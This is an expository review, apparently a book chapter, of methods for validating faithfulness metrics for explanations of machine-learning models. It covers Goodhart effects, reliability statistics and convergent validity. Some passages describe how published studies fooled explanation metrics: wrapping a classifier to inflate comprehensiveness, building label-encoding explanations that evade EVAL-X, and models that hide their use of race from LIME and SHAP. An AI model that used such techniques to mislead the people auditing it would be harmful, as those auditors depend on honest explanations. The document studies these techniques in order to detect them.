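The search took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ordering at each step still reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds. Occlusion, which no method can beat on the two metrics in the theorem, came fifth.

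Zhou and Shah draw a general conclusion, which they call the definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines an explanation method, namely "return the explanation with the highest score". Any explanation method d also defines a metric, such as

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖,

the distance from d's own answer with the sign reversed. Method d always gets a perfect score of zero on this metric. Few people would accept such a metric, since adopting it amounts to declaring d the best method in advance, but a less obvious version can go unnoticed. If a bank audited the Wells Fargo procedure with the variant of Faithfulness Correlation that Shanklin and colleagues derived from it, for example, it would always find its notices optimal.

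### Whether to optimize the metric

If Δ measures the quality of an explanation, there seems to be no reason to use LIME when a search finds explanations with a higher Δ. Zhou and Shah accept this conclusion and recommend their search to practitioners.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, train a neural network to produce attributions whose sums correlate as closely as possible with the changes in the explained model's output when features are removed. They also train it on examples from existing methods, after discarding those that do badly on any of ten faithfulness metrics. *DeepFaith* reports that the network scores best overall on the same ten metrics, which would be expected whether or not the metrics are valid.

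Guo and colleagues describe the best-scoring attribution as a theoretical "ground truth". They prove that if one attribution maximizes the correlation for every collection of removals, it is also optimal on six metrics that depend only on the order of features. But such an attribution does not always exist. In the three-feature model where a and b are largely redundant, the attribution that best fits single removals ranks c first, while the one that best fits removals of pairs ranks c last.

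The main objection to optimizing a metric is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen to an explanation score that was valid at first. Researchers may find that higher scores go with better explanations among existing systems. But systems later designed mainly to raise the score differ from the ones studied, so the relation may not hold for them.

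Zhou and Shah tested for this effect by scoring their search on four metrics that it had not optimized. It did best on one, the share of words one must remove to change the decision (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME, where lower is better). LIME did better on the two metrics that occlusion solves, with a rank correlation of 0.527 against 0.438 and a slightly higher rate of changed decisions. The fourth metric measures how steadily the score rises as words are inserted into an empty text, from least to most important. A random order beat every method on it. Zhou and Shah trace this to a flaw in the metric, because a good attribution ranks words that oppose the prediction last, so those words are inserted first and the score falls before it rises.

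These results rule out a severe form of overfitting, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because all four metrics delete or insert words and record how the same classifier responds. An error in that approach would affect them all. The metric on which the search ranked first also removes words in the same order as κ, and a score that falls quickly will usually cross the decision threshold early.

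The tests with planted words are more independent. Zhou and Shah gave sentences random labels, then inserted text that revealed the label, so an accurate classifier had to rely on that text. They measured precision, the proportion of the planted words that an explanation ranked at the top. With single planted words, the search, LIME and occlusion all had perfect precision. With whole sentences planted in one class only, the search had the highest precision, at 0.92 compared with 0.84 for LIME. With different sentences planted in each class, the search's precision fell to 0.67, below LIME and occlusion, which both had 0.72. Gradient also beat the search, at 0.70, although it had the lowest Δ of any method except random ordering.

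Zhou and Shah attribute this reversal to a mismatch between the metric and the task. When only one class has planted text, deleting that text makes the input look like the other class, so the score changes sharply. When both classes have planted text, deleting it leaves no evidence for either class. A search over x and f cannot solve this kind of test directly, because only the experimenters know which words they planted.

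The failure is more serious when someone can change the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to distinguish ordinary texts from texts with the rationale removed and texts containing only the rationale. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that left its output on ordinary texts unchanged, but reported no confidence in the predicted class when the rationale was missing and full confidence when only the rationale was present. The predictions and rationales for ordinary reviews stayed the same, yet comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one method. For words highlighted at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the original classifier. The scores correctly describe how the wrapped classifier treats altered texts, but no longer indicate how it treats ordinary ones. A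 regulator who receives both the model and the explanations from the company under review should take this possibility seriously.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated a metric, EVAL-X, by changing only the explanations. EVAL-X uses a separately trained model to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. Hsia and colleagues built explanations from words that occurred disproportionately often with the predicted label in the training data, without examining how the classifier had reached that label. The separate model was 83.7% accurate when given ten such words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full texts. This drop was too small for EVAL-X to detect that the explanations encoded the label.

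Hsia and colleagues object to optimizing a metric only when the metric can improve without any improvement in what people care about. They think that a good benchmark should invite optimization. For example, efforts to lower error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, produced real advances in computer vision.

Whether to optimize for κ therefore depends on what the metric is for. If a user wants to know which order of deleting words lowers the classifier's score fastest, the order with the best κ is the answer, and there is no reason to accept a worse one from LIME. The κ value then shows only how well the search worked. If the user wants to know what the classifier relies on in ordinary sentences, κ is at most an indicator. A high κ is poor evidence for an explanation selected for its κ, so the evidence has to come from tests not used to select it.

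### Agreement between methods

Some researchers compare explanation methods with each other instead of choosing a metric. The online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes two versions. Some treat a respected method, often SHAP or occlusion, as the reference and score other methods by their similarity to it, which in practice is the metric −‖e − d(x)‖. Others compare several methods and take high agreement as a sign that the methods have converged on a reliable explanation.

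Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method correctly identifies the most important of ten features 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both are right 64% of the time and they agree on a wrong answer only about 0.4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is more than 99% likely to be correct. If they share a faulty assumption and always make the same errors, they agree on every input, but their answer is still only 80% likely to be correct.

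Explanation methods are often related. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) groups methods by what they try to explain and finds high correlations among several that refine the plain gradient, but their agreement may show only that they estimate the same quantity. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself to make explanation methods agree, which would also produce agreement.

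Disagreement between explanation methods does not prove error either. *Order in the Court* (2021), which calls the practice of judging methods by whether they agree "agreement as evaluation", found low agreement overall, especially for a model built on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It concludes that rank correlation between methods does not measure their quality. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that the practice assumes there is a single ideal explanation, an assumption nobody has justified, and that similar explanations can have poorly correlated rankings. For example, two attributions might agree on the two words that matter but order twenty irrelevant words differently.

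### Agreement with human expectation

Some metrics compare explanations with human annotations instead of with another explanation method. The Pointing Game, a metric for image explanations, counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Wang and Wang tested it on a linear model that classifies handwritten digits, where multiplying a pixel by its weight gives its exact contribution to a digit's score. They changed the weight of the top-left corner pixel by the same amount for every digit. All ten digit scores rose equally, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the corner pixel now had the highest attribution, so the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%.

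The attributions were exact before and after the change, so the Pointing Game score cannot have measured how accurately they explained the digit's score. The low score is partly defensible, though, because the corner pixel adds equally to every digit's score and so doesn't affect the choice of "7" over "1". If the explanation is supposed to show why one digit won, ranking the corner first is misleading and deserves a low score, even though the metric doesn't use the model.

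Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, describes a "vicious cycle" that arises when people judge explanations by whether they match expectations. Evaluators who expect a cat classifier to rely on the cat will reject an explanation that correctly highlights the carpet, so they keep their mistaken belief about the model.

Ghidini proposes defining an explanation as a statistical quantity, such as the expected change in a model's output when one feature changes, and then testing whether a method estimates it accurately. The test no longer depends on human expectations, but the choice of quantity still does. By the duality, a method can score perfectly simply because someone chose the quantity it calculates, so that choice needs a separate defence, as the choice of a principal reason did for loan refusals.

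### An evaluation without ground truth

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) state that a metric should not share the assumptions of the methods it evaluates, and they propose a metric, AXE, that is meant to avoid this. They also want scores to reflect both the input and the model, and not to depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

Rawal and colleagues argue that metrics based on altered inputs break this rule. Some of these metrics use an attribution to predict the model's output on altered inputs and penalize the errors. They say LIME minimizes this penalty if the alterations are Gaussian noise and the errors are squared, while the gradient minimizes it as the noise shrinks, and SHAP does under another sampling scheme. The argument fits infidelity, which has this form. They also apply it to PGI, but it fits less well there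 because PGI measures only how far the output moves when noise is added to the top-ranked features and doesn't use the attributions to predict the output.

AXE works with tables of data and models that answer yes or no:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to x on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's answer for x from its answers for these neighbours.
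4. Repeat for every case, and report how often the prediction is right.

The published AXE algorithm does not exclude x from its own set of neighbours, so implementations need to add that step. Without it, when k = 1 and there are no ties, each case is its own nearest neighbour and every explanation gets a perfect score.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to conceal discrimination. These models decide real cases by a protected feature, such as race, but behave differently on synthetic inputs so that LIME or SHAP highlights a decoy feature instead. In all ten tests, AXE scored explanations that highlighted the protected feature above those that highlighted a decoy. PGI failed to do so in three tests and PGU in seven. This is good evidence that avoiding synthetic inputs protects a metric against models that treat such inputs differently.

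However, AXE shares an assumption with LIME. Both treat features as important if a simple model of similar cases can use them to reproduce the output. LIME fits a linear model to synthetic neighbours, while AXE averages the outputs for real ones. The assumption is reasonable if explanations are meant to help people predict the model's output, a purpose Rawal and colleagues take from user studies. But a feature can predict an output without influencing it.

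The AXE paper's own illustration has four clusters of points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that predicts yes whenever the first feature is positive. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names the first feature gets an AXE score of about 1.0, and one that names the second gets about 0.5, as it should. If we delete the clusters at (−2, 2) and (2, −2), the two features rise and fall together, so points with a similar second feature all get the same prediction. Both explanations then score about 1.0, although the model never uses the second feature. Only an input like (2, −2) could show which feature the model uses, and AXE excludes it because it no longer resembles the data.

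This weakness matters for the kind of concealment AXE is supposed to detect. If a lender's model uses race, and postcode closely tracks race among its applicants, an explanation that names postcode could score almost as well as one that correctly names race. The published tests did not include this difficulty, since the protected features scored 0.955 to 1.000 and the decoys 0.680 to 0.765. AXE is also solvable, because with 20 features and n = 3, a method could try all 1,140 possible sets on each case and return one that makes the neighbours' prediction correct, if any does.

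### Listing the shared assumptions

An auditor can look for overlaps of this kind before computing any scores. The auditor can start by describing the metric using the three parts of Shanklin and colleagues' specification: the altered inputs, the assessment rule and the aggregation rule. The description should also include anything else the metric depends on, such as replacement values, human annotations or a second model.

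Each explanation method needs a matching description, including how its developers trained and tuned it. A network trained on examples that a metric selected shares that metric's assumptions even if its design looks unrelated, and so may a language model that grades explanations it wrote itself. For two methods and two metrics, the descriptions might begin like this:

| Method or metric | Inputs it uses | What makes a feature important |
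|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (method) | one feature removed | its removal lowers the score |
| LIME (method) | random alterations near x | it has a large coefficient in a simple local model |
| Averaged comprehensiveness (metric) | top-ranked features removed in growing groups | its early removal lowers the score |
| AXE (metric) | real cases only | it lets a simple local model reproduce the output |

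Averaged comprehensiveness overlaps with occlusion in both columns, and AXE overlaps with LIME in the last.

The auditor next finds the explanation that maximizes the metric, by proof if possible and by search if not. If a competing method always produces that explanation, as occlusion does for deletion rank correlation, the auditor should disregard that method's score. Otherwise the maximum is still a useful upper limit, and a random explanation gives a baseline that any real method should beat.

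For each assumption that a method and a metric share, the auditor should then build a small model where that assumption is false and work out the correct ranking by hand from the stated claim. The model with two redundant features works for methods and metrics that remove one feature at a time, and the two clusters work for those that equate importance with prediction.

Some assumptions shared by the method and the metric are part of the claim being tested. If a notice is supposed to tell an applicant what would happen after correcting one entry, both the method and the metric should change one entry at a time. If the claim does not require the shared assumption, the auditor needs a test without it, preferably one that uses information the explanation method never had.

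## Measuring a metric's consistency and its agreement with other metrics

Once an auditor knows what a metric claims to measure and which assumptions it shares with the competing methods, they can test its scores for reliability and convergent validity. These tests come from psychology, and they also work for explanation metrics because they don't require known correct answers, although some of the numbers mean something different when applied to explanation metrics.

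### Images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted the psychologists' methods by treating the neural network as a patient, the explanation methods as tests, and the input images as psychologists, or raters, who each give the patient the same set of tests. The metric scores each explanation method on each image, and these scores rank the methods for that image. A consistent metric should produce much the same ranking on every image.

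Krippendorff's alpha measures this consistency:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Negative values indicate systematic disagreement. Suppose a metric ranks three methods on three images:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
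| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For complete rankings without ties, the disagreement between two ranks is the square of their difference.

1. Compare the ranks within each column. Method A has ranks 1, 1 and 2, so its three pairs contribute 0, 1 and 1. B contributes 1, 1 and 4, and C contributes 1, 0 and 1. The total is 10 over nine pairs, so Dₒ = 1.11.
2. Pool all nine ranks and compare every pair, ignoring the columns. Of the 36 pairs, 18 differ by one and nine differ by two, so Dₑ = (18 × 1 + 9 × 4) / 36 = 1.5.
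3. Then α = 1 − 1.11 / 1.5 = 0.26.

Method A has the best average rank, 1.33, and C has the worst, 2.67, but the ranking on one image poorly predicts the ranking on another. With many images, alpha nearly equals the average correlation between pairs of images' rankings. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) builds its reliability measure directly from those rank correlations.

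### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They explained its outputs with four methods, including SHAP and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the network.

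They scored the resulting heatmaps with two metrics, AOPC and "faithfulness". AOPC, a close relative of Pixel-Flipping, averages the fall in the network's score. Replacing the most relevant pixels first should produce a large fall, and replacing the least relevant first a small one. The "faithfulness" metric replaces single pixels and correlates the changes in the score with the attributions. Each metric came in two versions, one replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour and the other with random colours. For AOPC, the table gives alpha with up to 100 pixels replaced.

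| Metric and replacement | Alpha with edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first, average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, average colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness, average colour | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Faithfulness, random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |

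Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. Even that value depends on including the edge detector, which the metric ranked low on most images. Adding an obviously different method makes any metric look more consistent, so alphas are comparable only if they are computed on the same set of methods.

The order in which pixels were replaced also changed which method scored best. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input had the best average score if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP had the best if it was random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition doing best, SHAP third and gradient × input last.

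Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. One is that edge-like heatmaps give low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those areas with the average colour removes little that the network could use. Painting over an edge changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so the same heatmaps do badly when their most relevant pixels are painted over first. The other cause is that SHAP and gradient × input give negative relevance to pixels that count against the prediction, and the experiment treated the most negative pixels as the least relevant. Removing those pixels should raise the network's score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left little room for the score to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than a random order. Part of the reversal therefore depends on the definition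 of "least relevant", which could also mean closest to zero.

The experiment used one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that metrics *can* be inconsistent.

### What a low alpha means

Alpha describes the ranking from a single image, but most published comparisons average over thousands. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one image's ranking, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average. With an alpha of 0.48, averaging ten images gives a reliability of 0.90. Even with the lowest alpha in the table, 0.04, averaging 10,000 images gives 0.998. This fits Tomsett and colleagues' observation that the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals, while the scores of individual images varied widely.

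A team choosing one explanation method for a whole product could therefore rely on the average ranking to be repeatable, as long as its images resemble those in the test. The same metric is of little use to a doctor who wants to know which of two heatmaps of one scan is more faithful. Averaging also doesn't resolve the reversal between the two deletion orders, because each order produces a stable average ranking and the two rankings contradict each other.

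A low alpha also doesn't necessarily mean that the metric is flawed. Psychologists who rate one patient are all assessing the same person, but two images are different things to explain. Suppose one method is more faithful on photographs with plain backgrounds, another is more faithful on cluttered ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both. A perfect metric would rank each method first on half the images, and its alpha would be about zero. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* rules out such cases by adopting as an axiom that the ranking of methods stays the same across inputs.

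Test-retest reliability, the agreement between two runs of the same measurement, would help to separate chance from real differences. Tomsett and colleagues set it aside because their network and explanation methods always give the same result. But when the replacement colours are random, the metric's scores can still change between runs. If repeated runs on the same image agree but results still differ between images, chance does not explain the difference. The explanation methods may succeed on different images, or the network may react differently to the replaced pixels in each image.

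Alpha also depends on how the network was trained. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) applied eight metrics to 12 explanation methods on five image datasets. They compared ordinary networks with networks that were also trained on masked and blurred images, using an objective that discourages overconfidence. With the modified training, alpha on photographs of cars rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides the regions an explanation marks, but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for one that hides the unmarked regions. Averaged over all metrics and datasets, alpha rose by about 0.07.

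The improvement suggests that unfamiliar inputs cause some of the inconsistency, as critics of removal metrics suspected. A benchmark with more consistent rankings can also identify its best method with fewer images. Still, a team that has to explain an existing network cannot use the alpha of a retrained one.

### High consistency for the wrong reason

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same tests to metrics that remove nothing. They made two-by-two mosaics from two photographs of the class to be explained and two of other classes. Positive attribution should fall on the target-class photographs and negative attribution on the others. They added up the attribution in the right and wrong places to calculate measures used to assess classifiers, such as precision and sensitivity. Precision is the share of positive attribution that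 falls on the target photographs. Sensitivity is the positive attribution on the target photographs divided by the total absolute attribution there.

On 10,000 mosaics from ImageNet, the alphas ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for one network and from 0.52 to 0.67 for another. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the metrics are reliable in most cases, but most of the alphas for the second network are below the 0.65 threshold.

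Fresz and colleagues expected nearly random scores on mosaics of Bernese and Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs, because the two breeds are so hard to tell apart. Precision matched that expectation, with an alpha of 0.24, but sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98.

The signs of the attributions probably explain the difference. Some methods produce few negative attributions, especially when the classes look alike. Suppose a method puts +10 on the target photographs and +10 on the others, with only −0.1 on each. Its precision is 10 / 20 = 0.5, which correctly reflects that it cannot tell the breeds apart, but its sensitivity is 10 / 10.1 = 0.99. A method that balances positive and negative attributions would have a sensitivity of about 0.5, however well or badly it located the target. The ranking by sensitivity can therefore stay the same on nearly every mosaic because some methods consistently produce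 fewer negative attributions than others. Anyone who selected metrics by alpha alone would keep sensitivity here and discard precision.

### How well faithfulness metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated different metrics with each other and called the result "internal consistency reliability". Psychologists use that term for agreement among the items of one test, such as the questions on an anxiety scale. Two faithfulness metrics are more like two separate anxiety scales, so their correlation is evidence about convergent validity. The label matters because taking more measurements can improve low reliability but will not make two metrics agree if they measure different things.

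For heatmaps from a single method, the single-pixel faithfulness metric had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 with AOPC when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. AOPC scores from the two deletion orders had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77 with each other, but this probably shows disagreement. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are deleted first, and a low AOPC is good when the least relevant are, so a positive correlation means that the metrics disagree unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one set of scores. The likely reason is that the network's score collapses on some images whichever pixels are deleted first, which improves one metric and worsens the other.

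Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) made a wider comparison in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* and found little stable agreement between metrics. They applied 14 metrics to nine real methods and three dummies: random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They then compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. No pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three settings (two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10).

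That result is weaker than it sounds because each correlation is based on only 12 methods. After correcting for testing 15 pairs of faithfulness metrics, even a true correlation of 0.5 would usually not be significant. The sizes of the correlations are more informative. Faithfulness Correlation and a related single-pixel metric agreed fairly well on ImageNet (τ = 0.82 for one network and 0.73 for the other). Pixel-Flipping agreed with a version of itself that replaces patches instead of pixels (τ = 0.79 on CIFAR-10). The metrics in each pair follow almost the same procedure.

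Changing only the replacement colour could remove such agreement. The τ between Pixel-Flipping with one colour and Pixel-Flipping with another was sometimes below 0.2, whereas the patch version stayed above 0.85 throughout. If a researcher reports only one colour for a metric as sensitive as Pixel-Flipping, the result may be an artefact of that colour.

Metrics also conflict outside image recognition. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found conflicts for models that classify rows of a table. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass/fail metrics to explanations that language models had written for their answers to common-sense questions. Depending on the model, the two metrics gave opposite results for 36% to 54% of the explanations, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability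 Methods* (2022) responds to such conflicts by measuring how often each metric gives the more faithful of two explanations a better score, a property called diagnosticity.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

A correlation between two metrics is hard to interpret without other correlations to compare it with. A correlation of 0.5 might be good evidence that two metrics measure the same thing if unrelated metrics have correlations near zero, but not if those also correlate at 0.5. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table that provides these comparisons. It shows the correlations between measurements of at least two attributes, which they called traits, each measured by at least two methods.

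Suppose a team measures the faithfulness and readability of explanations, each in two ways: by calculation and by asking a language model to grade them. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the entries in brackets are the reliability of each measure, and the other entries are correlations between measures.

| | Faithfulness, calculated | Readability, calculated | Faithfulness, graded | Readability, graded |
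|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, calculated | (0.92) | | | |
| Readability, calculated | 0.15 | (0.94) | | |
| Faithfulness, graded | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Readability, graded | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 | (0.91) |

The two measures of faithfulness have a correlation of 0.30. If both are valid, this should exceed the correlations between faithfulness and readability, but the language model's grades for faithfulness and readability have a correlation of 0.65. The model seems to give high faithfulness grades to explanations it grades as readable. Its reliability is high (0.90), but reliability does not measure this problem.

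Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied this approach to explanations of a language model's internal parts. As the model reads a word, it represents the word and its context as a long list of numbers, h. A concept-based explanation treats a direction v in the space of such lists as a concept. One direction, for instance, responded to words such as "north", "west" and "eastern". For the faithfulness metrics, Li and colleagues disturbed the concept inside the model and recorded how much the output changed. They could push h slightly in the direction v or remove the concept completely:

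h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v.

They combined these two disturbances with four ways of measuring the change in output, and used seven of the eight possible metrics. Most of the readability metrics measured the similarity in meaning between the words associated with a concept.

Li and colleagues tested reliability first, on 100 concepts from each of two explanation methods. They computed each metric twice and correlated the results. They also divided the text into ten batches and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently the batches rank the concepts:

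α = J / (J − 1) · (σ²_all − Σσ²ⱼ) / σ²_all.

Here J is the number of batches, σ²ⱼ is the variance of the concepts' scores on batch j, and σ²_all is the variance of their total scores. If the batches agree, the same concepts tend to score high on each one, which makes the variance of the total much larger than the sum of the separate variances. For two batches with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the total has a variance of 3.2 and α = 2 × (3.2 − 2) / 3.2 = 0.75.

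They rejected the four metrics that scored below 0.9 on either test. One faithfulness metric and two readability metrics varied too much between batches. The fourth, LLM-Score, uses a language model to describe a concept and then to predict from the description where the concept will be active. It gave noticeably different results when run twice.

The cut-off of 0.9 is less strict than it seems next to the 0.65 that Tomsett and colleagues used, because Cronbach's alpha measures the consistency of the total over all batches, while Krippendorff's alpha measures the consistency of scores for a single image. With ten equally variable batches, Cronbach's alpha reaches 0.9 when the average correlation between batches is 0.47. The best metric in the CIFAR-10 experiment scored 0.48, so it would just pass an equivalent test on ten images. A metric that scores 0.8 on ten batches would reach 0.9 on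 about 23, so some rejected metrics may only have needed more text.

Rejecting LLM-Score also removed a metric that agreed with people's ratings of how readable the concepts' input words were slightly better than any surviving metric did. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the best surviving metric. Random error tends to lower such a correlation, so averaging several runs of LLM-Score might well have raised it. However, its correlation with ratings of the output words was only 0.12.

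Among the metrics that passed, the faithfulness metrics had correlations of about 0.5 with each other and 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability metrics. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. But every faithfulness metric scores how much the model's output changes after a disturbance, while every readability metric that passed scores how similar a set of words are in meaning. The correlations could therefore result from the difference in procedure or from the difference in what the metrics are supposed to measure. To separate the two, one would have to measure both qualities with the same procedure, as in the invented table. Campbell and Fiske considered this comparison essential, but Li and colleagues' table lacks it.

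### How a shared procedure inflates agreement

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the variance in a metric's scores comes from faithfulness, 50% from how the network reacts to a particular kind of damage, and 30% from random error, and that the three are unrelated. Two metrics that do the same kind of damage share the first two parts, so their correlation is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. If one metric instead does a kind of damage whose effects are unrelated to the other's, they share only faithfulness and their correlation drops to 0.2. The lower correlation better indicates how much of either score reflects faithfulness.

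Real results show the same pattern. Li and colleagues found higher agreement between faithfulness metrics that used the same disturbance or measured the change in output the same way. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the most consistent agreement was between two versions of AOPC that replaced the same pixels in the same order and differed only in the replacement colour, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.77.

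In concept-based explanations, removing a strongly active concept moves h a long way, and a long move in any direction may change the output. To test whether this explains the faithfulness metrics' correlation of 0.5, one could move h the same distance in a random direction, record the change in output, and check whether the metrics still correlate after controlling for that change. If the correlation nearly vanished, it would have reflected the size of the move.

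### How closely a new metric should agree with old ones

If a new metric's scores match those of an established metric almost perfectly, the new metric adds nothing except perhaps speed. Stassin and colleagues found such a match between Sparseness and Complexity, which both measure how concentrated an attribution is, with τ between 0.94 and 1.0. But if the new scores are unrelated to the old ones, the new metric may measure something else entirely.

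Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, offer a useful case because their metric works differently from most. They reason that an explanation of how a model uses its features should let us reconstruct the model's outputs. For each feature j, they derive a curve cⱼ that gives the feature's effect at each value. Some methods produce such curves directly. For SHAP, they sort cases into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the attributions in each bin. The explanation then becomes a predictor:

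g(x) = α₀ + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ),

where α₀ sets the overall level. Suppose the level is 0.6 and the curves give +0.3 for an applicant's income and −0.5 for their debts. The predictor returns 0.4, which one can compare with the model's actual output. The metric is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that g reproduces on new cases. Nothing but the level is adjusted to fit, so a flexible second model cannot make up for a poor explanation.

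They compared this metric with five established ones on 13 datasets, using four explanation methods. The pooled correlation in the table combines all datasets, models and methods. For the other column, they ranked the four methods for one model and one data split at a time, then averaged the correlations over 1,040 such comparisons.

| Established metric | Pooled correlation | Average correlation for one model at a time |
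|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Max-Sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |

The last column is more relevant to someone choosing a method, who usually has one model to explain. The columns differ most for infidelity, which is a squared error in the units of the model's output, so pooling mixes differences between explanations with differences in scale between datasets. A designer who reported only the pooled figure of 0.120 would wrongly conclude that the two metrics had little in common.

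The new metric agrees moderately with the two faithfulness metrics and hardly at all with the others, which measure how stable or concentrated an explanation is. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for. The agreement with the faithfulness metrics is also more persuasive than agreement between two versions of Pixel-Flipping, because the new metric compares predictions on real cases instead of altering them. But Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity both add up attributions and compare the sum with a change in the model's output, and the new metric adds up curves. All three therefore give better scores to explanations whose parts can be summed, which could make them agree on a model whose features interact strongly.

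Whether 0.45 is high enough depends partly on random error. If two metrics have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ and unrelated errors, their correlation cannot exceed √(ρ₁ρ₂). With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, for instance, the maximum is 0.69, and an observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to about 0.65 between error-free scores. Selbæk and Hammer add that their design cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the different scoring formulas and how much from the different ways of testing an explanation.

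No single target suits every new metric. A new metric should correlate clearly more with metrics of the same quality than with metrics of other qualities, and its designer should be able to say where it will disagree with older metrics and why. Selbæk and Hammer can do this for models with interactions. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each term contributes a third of the variance. A sum of curves, one per feature, cannot capture the product, so the highest R² it can reach is 0.67. An explanation that scores 0.65 is therefore nearly as good as a sum of curves can be, although 0.65 looks mediocre. Faithfulness Correlation provides no such limit. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the limit holds when features are independent, but it can fail when they are not. They calculate the limit using partial dependence, and on their real datasets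 48% of the results from other methods exceeded it.

### Whether validity can be studied without ground truth

Tomsett and colleagues focused on reliability because they thought, as Hedström and colleagues later did, that nobody can test a metric's validity without ground truth. In principle, construct validation offers a way to do so, and Li and colleagues' table applies it.

The CIFAR-10 experiment also provides evidence about validity. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, an edge detector that doesn't use the network scored better than SHAP. Even without ground truth, this counts against treating the score as a measure of faithfulness. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the network might happen to rely on edges. But Tomsett and colleagues explained how replacing pixels with the average colour would favour edge-like heatmaps whatever the network relied on, which makes that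 explanation less likely. Stassin and colleagues found a similar problem with their three dummy explanations. None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three low, and Pixel-Flipping ranked random noise well on one of the networks.

Such failures are more informative than successes. A valid metric is unlikely to score random noise above real explanations, whereas a correlation of 0.5 between two metrics is what we would expect if both measure faithfulness, both react to damage, or both do some of each. Without ground truth, researchers can often show that an interpretation of a score is wrong, and they can make a correct one more credible by ruling out alternatives. But they cannot measure how closely the score follows the true faithfulness of explanations, and Tomsett and colleagues are right on this narrower point.

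Correlations also cannot establish which of two conflicting metrics to keep, and sometimes it is a mistake to choose between them. Shanklin and colleagues point out that checking whether metrics converge can settle a dispute between two ways of estimating the same specification, such as two approximations to an agreed set of altered inputs, but not a dispute about which specification to use, such as sufficiency or comprehensiveness. If the replacement colour in Pixel-Flipping is just a means of removing information, two versions that differ only in that colour should agree, so a τ below 0.2 is evidence of a fault in at least one of them.

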